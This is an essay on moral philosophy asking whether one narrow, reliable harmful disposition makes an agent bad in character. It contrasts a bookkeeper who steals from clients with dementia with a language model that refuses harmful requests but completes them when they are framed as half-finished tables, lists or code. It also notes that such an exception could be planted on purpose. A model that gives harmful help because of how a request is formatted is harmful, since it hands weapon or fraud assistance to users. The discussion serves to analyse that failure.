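# Whether one narrow, reliable harmful disposition makes an agent bad in character

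## The question, two running cases and the terms needed

*Moral Character* (Badhwar, 2013) defines a person's moral character as the set of traits, good or bad, that make her the kind of person she is. Judging her character is different from judging whether one of her acts was right. Nearly everyone has both good and bad traits, and it is easy enough to describe a kind man who has a temper. It is harder to describe an agent who behaves well almost everywhere but reliably does serious harm in one kind of situation. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent has a bad character, a good character with one fault, or no character that a single word can describe. AI researchers now have a similar dispute about when to call an AI system misaligned.

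### Two cases

Imagine a bookkeeper who works for private clients. She is generous with her time, lends money to friends without pressing them to repay it, and reports her own billing errors even when nobody else would have found them. But whenever a client has dementia and she alone controls the account, she steals from it. She takes nothing if a daughter or a second signatory also sees the statements, and nothing from clients who are merely careless about money. Of her 150 clients, four have dementia and accounts that she alone controls. She has stolen from all four, and her conduct toward the other 146 is exemplary.

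The other case is a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, like the ones behind popular chatbots. It refuses when a user asks for help building a weapon or defrauding a pensioner, even if the user pleads, threatens or lies about the reason. But when the same request is written as a half-finished table, the model almost always fills in the empty cells, and its answers are accurate. Its other conversations are harmless, and many are useful.

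Philosophers discussed people like the bookkeeper long before anyone built such a model. *The Indeterminacy Paradox* (Vranas 2004) opens with a man who rescues people from burning buildings and volunteers at a camp for blind children, but who also swindles elderly people out of their savings and commits perjury for pay. Vranas thinks this man is neither good nor bad nor anything in between. But his argument concerns people who would behave deplorably in an "open list" of situations, meaning an indefinitely large number of varied ones. He allows that a model citizen who crushes ants for fun might still be good, partly because the wrong is not serious and partly because the habit may belong to a single recurring situation. The bookkeeper's wrongdoing is about as narrow as the ant-crusher's and about as grave as the swindler's, so neither answer simply carries over to her.

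### Dispositions, traits and practical wisdom

A disposition is a standing tendency to act, feel or reason in a certain way when certain conditions hold. A glass on a shelf, the stock example, is fragile although nothing has struck it, because it would break if something did. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) matches the "if" clause of such a sentence to the disposition's stimulus, which sets it off, and the other clause to its manifestation, which follows. This report uses "trigger" for the stimulus. The bookkeeper's trigger is sole control over the account of a client with dementia, and the manifestation is theft. The model's trigger is the half-finished table. A disposition is narrow when its trigger covers a small part of the situations the agent meets, however reliably the disposition then operates. The bookkeeper's and the model's dispositions are both narrow, and both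 are almost certain to manifest once the trigger occurs.

An agent can also have a disposition that never shows. On the simplest analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains why many philosophers find this too simple. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, yet it still seems fragile. Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, reply that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing.

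Adding a second signatory to every account stops the bookkeeper's thefts but does not remove her disposition to steal. Both camps can agree on this because her trigger already includes sole control, and she would steal again if the second signatory left. Similarly, a filter that removes half-finished tables before they reach the model changes what users receive without changing the model.

A character trait is a lasting disposition of action, feeling and motive for which a person can be morally assessed. A lasting preference for coffee over tea is a disposition too, but not a character trait, because nobody deserves praise or blame for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*, a character trait can have exceptions, so one lie does not show that a person lacks honesty. On the traditional view, however, a trait should appear across a wide range of relevant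 situations. Someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers does not, on that view, have the virtue of honesty.

By this standard, the bookkeeper's honesty is in doubt, but so is her dishonesty, since it appears in only one kind of situation. Some philosophers therefore speak of local traits, which operate in only one kind of situation, such as honesty in examinations. Badhwar argues that a very local trait could never be a virtue, because excellence requires fairly broad understanding. This argument concerns excellence, so it does not obviously rule out a local vice.

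A virtue is a morally excellent character trait and a vice is a morally bad one, and both involve more than conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a disposition to notice, value, feel, desire and choose in characteristic ways, as well as to act. A bookkeeper who kept straight accounts only because she feared an audit would therefore not be honest. She would have to treat a false entry's dishonesty as itself a reason not to make it. *Virtue Ethics* also says that virtue comes in degrees and that most fairly virtuous people have blind spots. For example, someone generally kind may be less kind to strangers with the wrong accent. It calls this kind of flaw trivial. Stealing from people who cannot remember their own bank balance is not trivial, and whether it could count as a blind spot is an open question.

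Aristotle's idea of vice is more demanding than the everyday one. As Badhwar explains it, vice corrupts a person's judgement along with her emotions and appetites, so that she chooses the wrong thing without seeing it as wrong. A weak-willed person judges correctly but gives in anyway. If the bookkeeper steals against her own decision and is ashamed of it, Aristotle would class her as weak-willed on this point. If she has persuaded herself that money its owner cannot remember is nobody's money, she is closer to vice. The case as described leaves both possibilities open.

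Practical wisdom is the ability to see what matters in a situation and what to do about it, and Aristotle held that every full virtue requires it. The usual contrast is with well-meaning adolescents, who intend to help but often misjudge what would help. An adolescent might hide a painful truth from a friend who badly needs to hear it, and think this kind. A practically wise adult would know better, and would also see which features of a situation count for more than others and which should not count at all. The bookkeeper acts as if a client's inability to check the statements were an opportunity, whereas someone with practical wisdom would see it as a reason to take extra care.

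### How a language model comes by its dispositions

A language model gets its dispositions from training. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a harmful document as easily as a helpful one. Developers then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. They show it examples of good answers, and they also score the answers it produces and adjust it toward the ones that score well. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A company that rents a finished model may fine-tune it again for its own purposes.

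None of this guarantees that a refusal learned on ordinary requests will carry over to every form a request can take. The exception for half-finished tables could come from a gap in the training examples, or someone could have put it there on purpose. The model's behaviour might look the same either way.

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when its aims or behaviour depart from what its developers or users intend, though researchers disagree about how large the departure must be. The term is not in itself a moral judgement, since a model that did what a criminal developer intended would be aligned with that developer.

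### Five verdicts that are easy to confuse

People who hear about the bookkeeper might say that she is not fully good, that she has a bad trait, that she is bad overall, that she is evil, or that she is to blame for what she did. Someone can accept any one of these claims without accepting the next, though people tend to confuse them in conversation.

The claim that she is not fully good is the weakest, because it is true of almost everyone. Even philosophers who put virtue at the centre of ethics think full virtue is rare. Curzer (2023) objects to reserving the word "virtue" for the ideal case, since nobody would then count as virtuous. A person can also fall short of full goodness without having a bad trait. Suppose the bookkeeper was tempted to steal from those unwatched accounts but resisted every time. Aristotelians would call her continent, meaning that she does the right thing but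 has to struggle against a contrary desire. She would lack full virtue without having a vice of theft.

The actual bookkeeper does not resist, and if she is responsible for the disposition, it is hard to deny that she has a bad trait. But the claim that she is bad overall is about her character as a whole and needs a further argument. Even if a person is not good, it does not follow that she is bad. Vranas compares a person of extremes to a lake with many very hot and many very cold areas, which has no overall temperature, not even a mild one. It is uncertain whether one narrow vice could leave a person in that condition, but the comparison shows that "good", "bad" and "in between" may not be the only options.

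Calling someone evil goes further than calling them bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) separates a broad sense of the word, which covers any wrong or flaw and even a toothache, from a narrow sense that picks out only the most despicable acts and characters. This section uses the narrow sense. Barry's *Extremity of Vice and the Character of Evil* sets a stricter test, on which nobody is evil if there could be a morally worse sort of person. Barry applies this to Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the Nazi death camps. If Hitler was a worse sort of person than Eichmann, then Eichmann was not evil, whatever else was wrong with him. On the same test, someone who thought the bookkeeper bad overall could still say that she is not evil, because a person who robbed the same clients and enjoyed frightening them would be worse.

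Blaming her for what she did is different from judging her character, and either can be warranted without the other. Even if a severe critic calls her evil for her disposition alone, there was no theft to blame her for in the years before her first client with dementia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man named Chester who wants to molest children and would do it if he thought he could get away with it, but never does because there is a police station across the street from the playground. He deserves no blame for his behaviour in this respect, although the encyclopedia holds that he does deserve blame for being that kind of person. Conversely, a bookkeeper who knowingly stole once and would never do it again is to blame for that theft but has no settled trait of stealing. Vranas makes a similar point about praise, arguing that someone who would be a coward in every danger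 but one may still deserve a medal if that one is the only danger he has ever faced.

Some of these terms may not apply to the language model. Only a moral agent can do evil or deserve blame, which is why people don't condemn a hurricane or a rattlesnake, and it is unsettled whether a language model is a moral agent. Someone who is sure that it isn't can still say that the model has a harmful disposition and ask whether one such disposition is enough to make the whole system misaligned. This is much the same problem as judging the bookkeeper's character as a whole from one bad trait.

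### The main answers, and where a judge would start

On one view, a single vice spoils the whole character. The reciprocity of the virtues, the thesis that whoever fully has one virtue has them all, supports this view. Others weigh the good traits against the bad, much as a grade point average combines strong and weak marks. Some let the worst trait decide. For example, on the extremity account of evil, a sufficiently extreme vice makes a person evil despite some modest virtues. The rival consistency account requires that the person lack virtue throughout. Still others, including Vranas, give up on whole-agent verdicts, which judge the agent good or bad rather than only a trait or an act. They would have people judge only how someone behaves in a limited range of situations.

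Before choosing among these, a judge has to establish whether the disposition exists and whether it is as narrow as it looks. The bookkeeper's real trigger might be any client who cannot check the statements, in which case she had only four victims mainly because few of her clients fit that description, not because she held back. The judge then needs to know what the disposition shows about her values, because stealing out of contempt for confused old people suggests a different character from stealing in a panic over debt. Her values also bear on whether she was honest with the other 146 clients or only careful. Once the judge has a view of both the good and the bad conduct, the judge can ask whether they combine into a verdict on the whole person, and whether that verdict would permit expecting other wrongs from her, refusing to trust her with money, or punishing her more heavily than the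 thefts alone would warrant.

The same order suits the language model. Testers can map its trigger by sending it one request in thousands of forms, which no one could do with a bookkeeper. But it is much less clear that the model has values to find.

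## Establishing that the disposition exists and how narrow it is

### What an overall rate can hide

An agent with a narrow harmful disposition may do very little harm overall, because the trigger is rare. If the trigger occurs in 1 situation in 1,000, and the agent does harm in 95% of those situations and in no others, it does harm in 0.095% of all situations. An erratic agent with no trigger could do harm equally often by lapsing at random, through tiredness or carelessness. Over a million situations, each agent would do about 950 harmful things. The narrow agent would do all of them in the 1,000 situations that contain the trigger, while the erratic agent would do only about one of them there.

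Someone who knows only the overall rate therefore cannot tell the narrow agent from the erratic one. When the trigger is present, the narrow agent acts harmfully 95% of the time and the erratic one 0.095% of the time.

Watching an agent in randomly chosen situations is a slow way to tell whether it is narrow or erratic. The chance of seeing at least one harmful act in n situations is 1 − (1 − 0.00095)ⁿ, which reaches 95% only when n is about 3,150. Even then, a single harmful act won't show which kind of agent did it. But an observer who suspects what the trigger is, and can arrange for it to occur, may need only one trial, because harm in that trial is a thousand times as likely from the narrow agent as from the erratic one.

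The bookkeeper has stolen from 4 of her 150 clients, or 2.7%. An auditor who checks 20 clients at random has a 56% chance of picking none of the four. If the auditor checks all 150, the pattern is hard to miss, because a thief who chose four clients at random would pick exactly those four about once in 20 million tries. That figure means somewhat less if the auditor searched for anything the victims shared, since any four people have something in common. The record is weaker evidence of how reliably she steals. Someone who stole at only half of her opportunities would have a 1 in 16 chance of stealing at all four.

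In ordinary life, people don't see a random sample of each other's behavior either. Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of *Lack of Character*, warns that even close friends see a person on a limited number and variety of occasions, and should hesitate to draw confident conclusions from them. Casual observation is especially unlikely to reveal the bookkeeper's disposition, because her trigger is absent whenever anyone else looks at the statements.

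Psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring personality. They commonly averaged a person's behaviour over many situations and treated the variation as error. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2003) describes two imaginary people with the same average level of aggression. One, a bully, attacks people he has power over and is friendly to those who have power over him. The other, a rebel, does the opposite. Their motives are probably quite different, even though their scores are the same.

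In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) drew on a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp to find out whether such patterns last. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded what the child did when a peer teased or threatened them, when a peer made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers scored each child's verbal aggression against the average for the same situation, so a child who shouted when teased would not stand out if most children did. This gave each child an "if-then" profile, made up of statements such as "if an adult warns this child, the child is more aggressive than others."

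If the variation had been just error, a child's profile from one set of occasions would not have resembled the same child's profile from another. In the two cases Mischel and Shoda use as illustrations, the profiles correlated at 0.89 for one child and 0.49 for the other, where 1 means an identical shape and 0 means no relation. Macmillan's figure *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, based on the same camp, shows two children who were about equally aggressive overall but in very different situations.

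This is good evidence that stable if-then patterns exist and that an average can hide them. It is weaker evidence about people like the bookkeeper. The camp treated children with behaviour problems, and the researchers chose situations that came up often. Nobody could collect 167 hours of observations on a trigger that occurs once in a thousand situations.

### A single act, bad luck and a trigger that never came

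The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that if you see a man kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it, you will call the act vicious without asking whether he would do it again. Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, agree that one kick does not prove a settled trait, but they think it has something to do with the man's character. If you knew him and thought there was no viciousness in him at all, the kick would puzzle you. You might ask whether he felt threatened by the dog, whether he was in a normal state of mind, or whether you had misjudged him.

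The same questions apply to the bookkeeper's first theft. She might have been ill, or mistaken about whose money it was. If no such explanation fits, the theft is some evidence about what she is like, but it isn't enough to tell what would lead her to steal again. By the fourth theft under the same conditions, illness and error are much less plausible.

Someone with no unusual disposition may also cause harm repeatedly because he has the bad luck to keep meeting conditions in which most people would do the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure pressed participants to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 65% of the participants continued to a level they believed was lethal. A participant unlucky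 enough to enter four such experiments might end up with a worse record than the bookkeeper's, but that record would be little evidence of how he differed from other people.

Doris counts behaviour as good evidence of a trait only if it departs from what most people do in that situation. Being talkative at a party where nearly everyone is talkative does not make someone an extravert. Anyone judging a bookkeeper who steals from a client with dementia should therefore ask what other bookkeepers do when they have sole control over such a client's account. If most of them steal, the thefts mainly show that nobody should have such access, but if hardly any do, the explanation is probably something about her. Doris adds that a whole population could in principle share a trait, so common bad behaviour may still reflect a failing of character.

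People also have some influence over which situations they end up in. Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, says he pays his bills every month while a wealthier neighbour goes into debt by spending lavishly on mistresses. He might behave no better in the neighbour's position, but his character helps explain why he is not in that position. If the bookkeeper had sought out clients with dementia and talked their families out of adding a second signatory, she could hardly blame her circumstances.

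A disposition that has never had the chance to show is harder to judge. The bookkeeper might have a twin who shares all her beliefs, desires and habits but works in a town of young families. The twin has never had a client with dementia and has never stolen anything. If only actual thefts counted against a person's character, the twin would have a better character than her sister just because her clients were different.

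Harman (2009), in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, discusses a proposal by Maria Merritt that a character trait is a regularity in what someone actually does, with no implications for what they would do in other situations. On this view, perhaps the Germans who failed to resist the persecution of the Jews were horrible people, whereas people in Connecticut were not, even if they would have acted the same way in Germany. Harman thinks it more reasonable to believe in traits of this sort than in traits that extend to situations a person never meets.

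If every untriggered disposition to do serious wrong counted against a person, Milgram's findings suggest that most people would have a grave fault. The proposal avoids this uncomfortable result, though Plato seems to have been willing to accept something like it. Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, recalls a story from the *Republic* in which souls choose their next lives. One man has lived decently in a well-ordered city, out of habit and without philosophy. Given a free choice, he chooses to be a tyrant. Kupperman thinks the obvious comment is that the man was never truly virtuous.

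But the Connecticut example conflates having a disposition with being the sort of person who could acquire one. Years under a dictatorship might have changed the people of Connecticut, but the twin would steal without changing at all if a client with dementia gave her sole control of an account tomorrow. That seems to count against her character now, for the same reason it counts against her sister's, although she has done nothing to be blamed for. Her disposition is hard to detect because she hasn't stolen anything. A judge would need to test her with a dummy account or find some sign of how she already thinks, such as a remark that money its owner has forgotten belongs to nobody. A general suspicion that anyone would steal if they could get away with it is not evidence about her.

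### How wide the trigger is

We could describe the bookkeeper's disposition narrowly, as stealing from clients with dementia whose accounts she alone controls, or much more widely, as exploiting anyone who cannot find out. Both descriptions fit all four thefts, but the wider one also covers stealing from a seven-year-old heir, a client in a coma or the estate of someone who has died. It might also cover acts that don't involve money, such as reading an unconscious patient's diary or breaking a promise made to someone on his deathbed.

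She owns up to unnoticed billing errors and leaves careless clients alone, so she does not simply take whatever she can get away with. But those clients could have checked, and we can't infer from her honesty toward them how she would treat other people who are unable to check.

How reliable the disposition looks also depends on how we describe its trigger. If the trigger is "handles a client's account", she steals in 4 of 150 cases. If it is "has sole control over the account of a client with dementia", she steals in 4 of 4. A judge could always get a perfect rate by narrowing the description until it named the four victims, but a good description has to cover cases that nobody used in writing it, or it is useless for predicting what she will do with the next client.

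Psychologists faced the same choice when they defined the situations in their studies. Earlier researchers had mostly used places and activities, such as dining halls or arithmetic tests. Mischel and Shoda argue that a child's behaviour in a dining hall, however stable, predicts little about the child anywhere else. Before the camp study, researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted when they said a description applied, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The features that stood out were whether the other person was being pleasant or unpleasant and whether that person was an adult or a child. These kinds of interaction can occur in any dining hall or playground.

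The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who feels criticised and reacts defensively both at the bowling alley and at the office, though an observer would see little in common between the two places. Describing the bookkeeper's trigger as "has dementia" might be as superficial as describing this man's trigger as "is at the bowling alley".

One way to choose between descriptions is to start from a case in which the harm occurs and change one feature at a time. Adding a second signatory is already known to stop the thefts, as is replacing the dementia with mere carelessness. A useful new case would keep sole control but replace the dementia with another reason the client cannot check, such as a coma. If she steals from that client too, that supports the wider description. If she doesn't, something about dementia in particular may matter to her, perhaps that the client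 no longer seems to her quite a person. A further test could keep the dementia but remove the money, to see whether she also breaks promises that the client will not remember.

No one could run most of these tests on real clients, so a judge would have to rely on dummy accounts and old records. Changing one feature at a time also tests only cases similar to a known trigger, so it could miss an unrelated disposition, such as a habit of lying to tax inspectors.

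Testers can give the language model the same harmful request in a half-finished list, a questionnaire or a piece of computer code with a gap in it, instead of a half-finished table. If the model fills in all of these, its trigger is any text with a gap to complete, and a filter that catches only tables will leave most of the problem in place.

Another way to choose is to look for a motive that the cases share. Montmarquet imagines a man who tells the truth only to members of his fraternity. This shows that he does so because they are fellow members, and not for any better reason, so we can predict that he would lie to a member he mistook for an outsider. Similarly, if the bookkeeper steals because she thinks an unnoticed loss harms nobody, we should expect her to rob the client in the coma, even before anyone has tested this. We should not expect it if she steals because one of these clients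 reminds her of a father who cheated her, and she has come to see the others the same way. If we know the motive, we can work out how wide a disposition is from far fewer cases than we would need by counting, although people are often wrong about their own motives and sometimes lie about them.

It also matters whose view of the situation a judge uses. Montmarquet reports Gopal Sreenivasan's objection to experiments that count people as dishonest for pocketing stray coins, when those people may not have thought honesty was at issue. Montmarquet replies that seeing when a virtue is called for is part of having it. So someone who walks past a man slumped in a doorway without noticing that he needs help is failing to be generous.

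I think both have a point, because they serve different purposes. To predict what the bookkeeper will do, a judge has to know how the situation looks to her. If she sees forgotten money as unclaimed, then her trigger is money that looks unclaimed to her. But seeing it that way doesn't excuse her, because an honest person wouldn't.

### Whether a narrow disposition counts as character

Some philosophers would say that the exact trigger doesn't matter, because a disposition as narrow as the bookkeeper's is not part of her character. In a 1999 paper that Kupperman quotes, Harman defined character traits as broad dispositions that help to explain what they are dispositions to do, and added, "Narrow dispositions do not count." His examples were a person who is afraid only of roller coasters and a person who is reluctant to speak in history class but nowhere else. By this standard, the bookkeeper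 is disposed to steal from certain clients but does not have the trait of dishonesty.

Kupperman replies that the examples persuade us because they sound more like a tic or a hang-up than a trait. Many dispositions are broader than a fear of roller coasters but narrower than boldness in every possible situation. People used to describe someone as honest about money but less so about sex, or as brave in physical danger but not when facing rejection. They also said that someone was "capable of great cruelty", which did not mean that cruelty was likely on any particular occasion. On Kupperman's view, the bookkeeper's narrow disposition can be a character trait, and he would describe her as honest in most money matters but not with clients who cannot check.

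Montmarquet thinks that Kupperman is partly attacking a position Harman doesn't hold. Kupperman suggests that Harman's argument gets its force from treating virtue as near-perfection, but Harman needs only the claim that an honest person is honest in a reasonable variety of situations. This criticism is fair, but Kupperman's point about the examples still stands. A fear of heights is broad, since it affects what a person does on ladders, bridges and balconies, but it is no more a moral trait than a fear of roller coasters. A teacher who humiliates the one pupil with a stammer, and only in history class, has a disposition as narrow as the reluctant speaker's, yet most people would hold it against him. The fear of roller coasters seems to fall outside character because it reflects nothing the person values, not because it is narrow.

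Harman later softened his position, writing in 2009 that social psychology does not disprove the existence of character traits, but only shows that it is less obvious than people assume. He still thought there was more reason to believe in vicious acts than in vicious characters, and he preferred arranging institutions to keep people out of situations where they will act badly. For the bookkeeper, this means condemning the four thefts and requiring a second signatory.

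Doris counts narrow dispositions as part of character but doubts that people have broad ones. He thinks these narrow, or local, traits can be so fine-grained that someone might reliably help in one situation and reliably refuse in another that looks almost the same. He also denies that good traits reliably come with other good traits, and bad with bad, so a single personality can contain both. On his account, the bookkeeper has a local vice alongside many local virtues, and her generosity to friends and honesty with other clients are no reason to doubt the thefts. Since he expects small changes in a situation to bring out different dispositions, he would also hesitate to accept that she exploits anyone who cannot find out.

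Doris also suggests that we might expect a brave person to stand firm almost every time, but that someone who falters only now and then may already count as a coward. If bad traits generally need less consistency than good ones, the bookkeeper's conduct could be too inconsistent to show that she is honest but still be enough to show that she is dishonest.

The evidence for Doris's general picture is disputed, partly because psychologists disagree about how to interpret the low correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations. Rachana Kamtekar also objects, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), that the experiments test for isolated dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, which is not what traditional virtue ethics means by character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that someone can look inconsistent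 to others while acting consistently with her own values and plans. The bookkeeper might believe that she owes honesty only to people who can rely on her, and that a client who no longer knows he has a bookkeeper cannot. Her honesty and her thefts would then come from the same belief.

Mischel and Shoda's work gives some support to looking for a common source. They treat the whole if-then profile as an expression of one personality, so the bookkeeper's thefts would be as much a part of her as her honesty, not an error to average away. But as Christian Miller points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone could accept their model and still believe only in very narrow traits.

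Miller proposes that most people have mixed traits. These are broad, like the traditional virtues and vices, but they contain both good and bad dispositions, and are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. On this view, the bookkeeper would be neither honest nor dishonest. She would have one broad trait concerning other people's money, which leads her to return overpayments in some conditions and to steal in others.

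Miller's idea fits her better than calling her honest, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that her good and bad conduct come from a single trait, when they might come from two unconnected ones, and we can't tell which from four thefts. Miller also meant it to describe most people, whose failures are usually less serious than robbing clients with dementia at every opportunity. A trait that includes robbing them may well be bad enough to be a vice, whatever else it includes.

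### Whether "too narrow to be character" excuses too much

We can test Harman's original rule on a worse case, that of a nurse who poisons patients, but only those who have no relatives, and only on nights when she works alone. Each condition makes her disposition narrower and makes her harder to catch. The rule would count the broad disposition of a reckless poisoner, who attacked patients of every kind on every shift, against his character, but it would not count the nurse's disposition against hers. This is hard to believe, because choosing victims more carefully does not seem to make her character any better.

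A defender of the rule can answer that the nurse is still a murderer, and that the hospital still knows enough to keep her away from patients. The rule only stops us from criticising her as a person. This answer is right about the murders, but it gives up a criticism that seems plainly deserved. To poison only patients whom nobody will miss, she has to find out who has visitors, keep track of the rota, and stay willing to kill while she waits. Her trigger is narrow, but unlike a fear of roller coasters, it involves planning that takes up a good part of her working life.

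The opposite rule counts any bad disposition against a person, however narrow it is. Under this rule, a man has a fault if he under-reports his golf score by a stroke whenever he plays his brother-in-law. We can accept that result, though it may seem too strict, because the fault is a small one. It is small because little is at stake, and it would still be small if he cheated everyone he played.

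The narrower a harmful disposition is, the less other wrongdoing we should expect from the agent. The golfer's employer has little reason to go through his expenses. If the bookkeeper's trigger is as narrow as it first looks, most of her other clients have little reason to recheck their accounts unless they begin to lose their memory.

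## Finding out what the disposition says about the agent's values

Suppose a judge is sure that the bookkeeper steals from every client with dementia whose account she alone controls, but doesn't know why. The bookkeeper might have misunderstood whose money it is, be unable to stop herself, or give in to a temptation she hates. She might not think of these clients as people she can wrong, or she might believe she is right to take the money. The same sums would be missing from the same four accounts in each case, but we would think very differently of her depending on the reason.

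### Five explanations of the same thefts

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates ignorance of particular facts from ignorance of what people should do. A man who gives someone medicine to save him, and kills him with it, is ignorant of a fact, and he deserves pardon if he is pained by what he did. But someone who doesn't know that stealing is wrong deserves blame for not knowing. If the bookkeeper had misread her fee agreement and thought the clients owed her the money, she would have no reason to hide the withdrawals. On learning the truth, she would be upset and pay the money back, and the episode would show little about her character beyond carelessness.

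The fact that the thefts stop when a client's daughter also sees the statements doesn't rule out an honest mistake, because a daughter would catch honest mistakes too. The judge should therefore look at what the bookkeeper enters before anyone corrects it. If she had misread the agreement, she would enter the same wrong charge on the accounts a daughter also sees, and the daughter would query it. If she were just muddled, some of her errors would favour the clients. If each of 12 wrong entries were as likely to favour the client as the bookkeeper, the chance of all 12 favouring her would be 1 in 4,096.

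Compulsion is harder to define. Aristotle calls an act forced only if its cause is external and the agent contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off, and he thinks it ridiculous to say that pleasant things force us to pursue them. Watson (1975) uses a wider idea in *Free Agency*, where he argues that we tend to think of a kleptomaniac's thefts as unfree because her desire to steal operates more or less independently of her judgement about what is worth doing. We might expect her to take things she has no use for, steal at foolish moments, and look for help.

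Lawyers sometimes ask whether a defendant would have acted the same way with a policeman at his elbow. Even a client's daughter looking on is enough to stop the bookkeeper from stealing, so she has some control. This isn't conclusive, because a person might be able to resist an urge only when the penalty is certain and immediate. It would help to know whether she ever tried to avoid the temptation, for example by passing these accounts to a colleague.

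A real compulsion would excuse much of what she did, but it might not settle what she is like. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined two addicts, one who hates his addiction and one who is happy with it. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that neither controls what he does, but they differ in whether the drug-taking expresses who they are. A bookkeeper who couldn't stop stealing and was delighted about it would still show us something bad about herself.

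If she is weak-willed and steals against her own decision, we would expect her to be ashamed even when nobody has noticed. She might return some of the money anonymously or urge a client's family to appoint a second signatory. She would probably also resist now and then, so her record of four thefts in four opportunities counts somewhat against this explanation. If covering up each theft took several false entries over several weeks, that also counts somewhat against it, because she had time to think between entries. Weakness of will is a fault, and a serious one when it harms other people, but it leaves her judgement about right and wrong intact.

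She might instead be scrupulously honest with everyone she thinks she owes honesty to, but not think she owes it to these four clients. Then she wouldn't struggle before stealing or regret it afterwards. She would probably also neglect the same clients in ways that bring her no money, such as talking about them as if they weren't in the room, or failing to challenge a care home that overcharges them. She would hide the thefts from relatives, but make little effort to hide them from the clients. A lecture on theft would do no good, because she already disapproves of theft. She might stop if one of the clients had a lucid afternoon, recognised her and asked how her children were. This explanation counts heavily against her, because she should be able to see that people can be wronged even while they are confused.

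Finally, she might endorse what she does. She may think that the clients' families have abandoned them and that she has earned the money by being the only one who visits. She would then defend the thefts to a friend she trusted, and might teach an assistant to steal too. Learning more about dementia would change nothing. Her only regret would be getting caught, so she would still hide the thefts. This is usually the worst of the five, because her own moral views now support the harm.

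Concealment therefore tells a judge very little, because we would expect some of it under every explanation except an honest mistake. Stopping when watched isn't much more informative. It makes a strong compulsion unlikely, but weak, indifferent and convinced thieves all have reason to wait until nobody is looking. A judge would learn more from how the bookkeeper feels about an undiscovered theft, and from how she treats these clients when she has no money to gain. From what we know of her, a mistake and a compulsion both look unlikely. Weakness is possible, but nothing in her record suggests that she tried to stop.

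### When her own reasoning supports the theft

For Aristotle, a weak-willed person acts against her deliberate choice and a vicious person acts on his, though they may do the same things. In Book 7 of the *Ethics*, he quotes an old joke that the people of Miletus aren't stupid but do what stupid people do, and says that weak-willed people likewise aren't unjust but will do unjust things.

Aristotle compares weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in attacks, and vice to dropsy, which is continuous. The weak-willed person tends to regret what she has done, and she can be cured because she still has the right idea of what to aim at. The vicious person stands by her choice, and Aristotle thinks she is incurable. In Book 5 he adds that unjust acts show that a person is unjust when she does them by choice.

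Regret therefore looks like the best test, but scholars disagree about whether Aristotle's vicious person feels any. On the usual reading, she is like a virtuous person with the wrong principles. She has a settled view of the good life and pursues it with a clear conscience. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Vice*, thinks she has no settled principles. On his reading, she goes after whatever seems pleasant at the time and can be full of regret afterwards, but only about the bad consequences for herself.

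If Müller is right, a judge has to ask what the bookkeeper regrets. If she weeps when the police arrive, she could be weak or vicious. Regret over a theft that nobody discovered is much better evidence of weakness, especially if she is troubled because the client had to move to a worse care home.

An inner struggle is also ambiguous. Müller thinks that people who do evil on principle, such as a money-hungry man running a Ponzi scheme, are closer to a perverted kind of self-controlled person, because they have to overcome natural affection for others. The bookkeeper might be fond of her clients and have to harden herself before each withdrawal. She would feel as torn as a weak-willed thief who had decided not to steal, but her decent feelings would oppose her decision.

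Rachel Barney's *Becoming Bad* (2020) explains how a person's reasoning could come to support wrongdoing. On her reading of Aristotle, a bad person's reason endorses what he does through rationalisation, denial and similar kinds of motivated reasoning, which hide the right aims from him and keep his bad habits going. If the bookkeeper tells herself that forgotten money belongs to nobody, she may have started doing so to quiet her unease after a theft.

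One way to test whether she holds this as a principle is to ask whether she would apply it when she stood to lose. Suppose her own mother had dementia and another bookkeeper emptied the account. If she would call that theft, then she treats money as unclaimed only when she is the one taking it. On Barney's reading, this doesn't clear her of vice, because vice normally involves this kind of self-serving reasoning, even though she might seem less bad than a thief who sincerely believes in the principle.

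Weakness can also turn into vice. In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, Badhwar (2014) discusses Aristotle's warning that power perverts even the best rulers. She suggests that a ruler surrounded by flatterers comes to believe he is acting for the public, and eventually that his tyrannical acts are justified. Having four clients who never complain may affect the bookkeeper similarly. She may have taken the first client's money in a panic over debt, intending to repay it, but had an excuse ready by the time she stole from the fourth. In that case, no single explanation covers all four thefts. Badhwar also observes that everyone is prone to self-deception, and that when people notice it, some try to change and others decide they are only human.

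### Whether she values honesty

So far we have treated the bookkeeper's regrets and excuses as evidence of what she values. But philosophers disagree about what it is to value something, and this matters most when a person's words and conduct conflict. Suppose she sincerely says on Sunday that she ought to be honest with every client, then on Monday steals from one who has dementia. Whether she values honesty depends on which account of valuing is correct.

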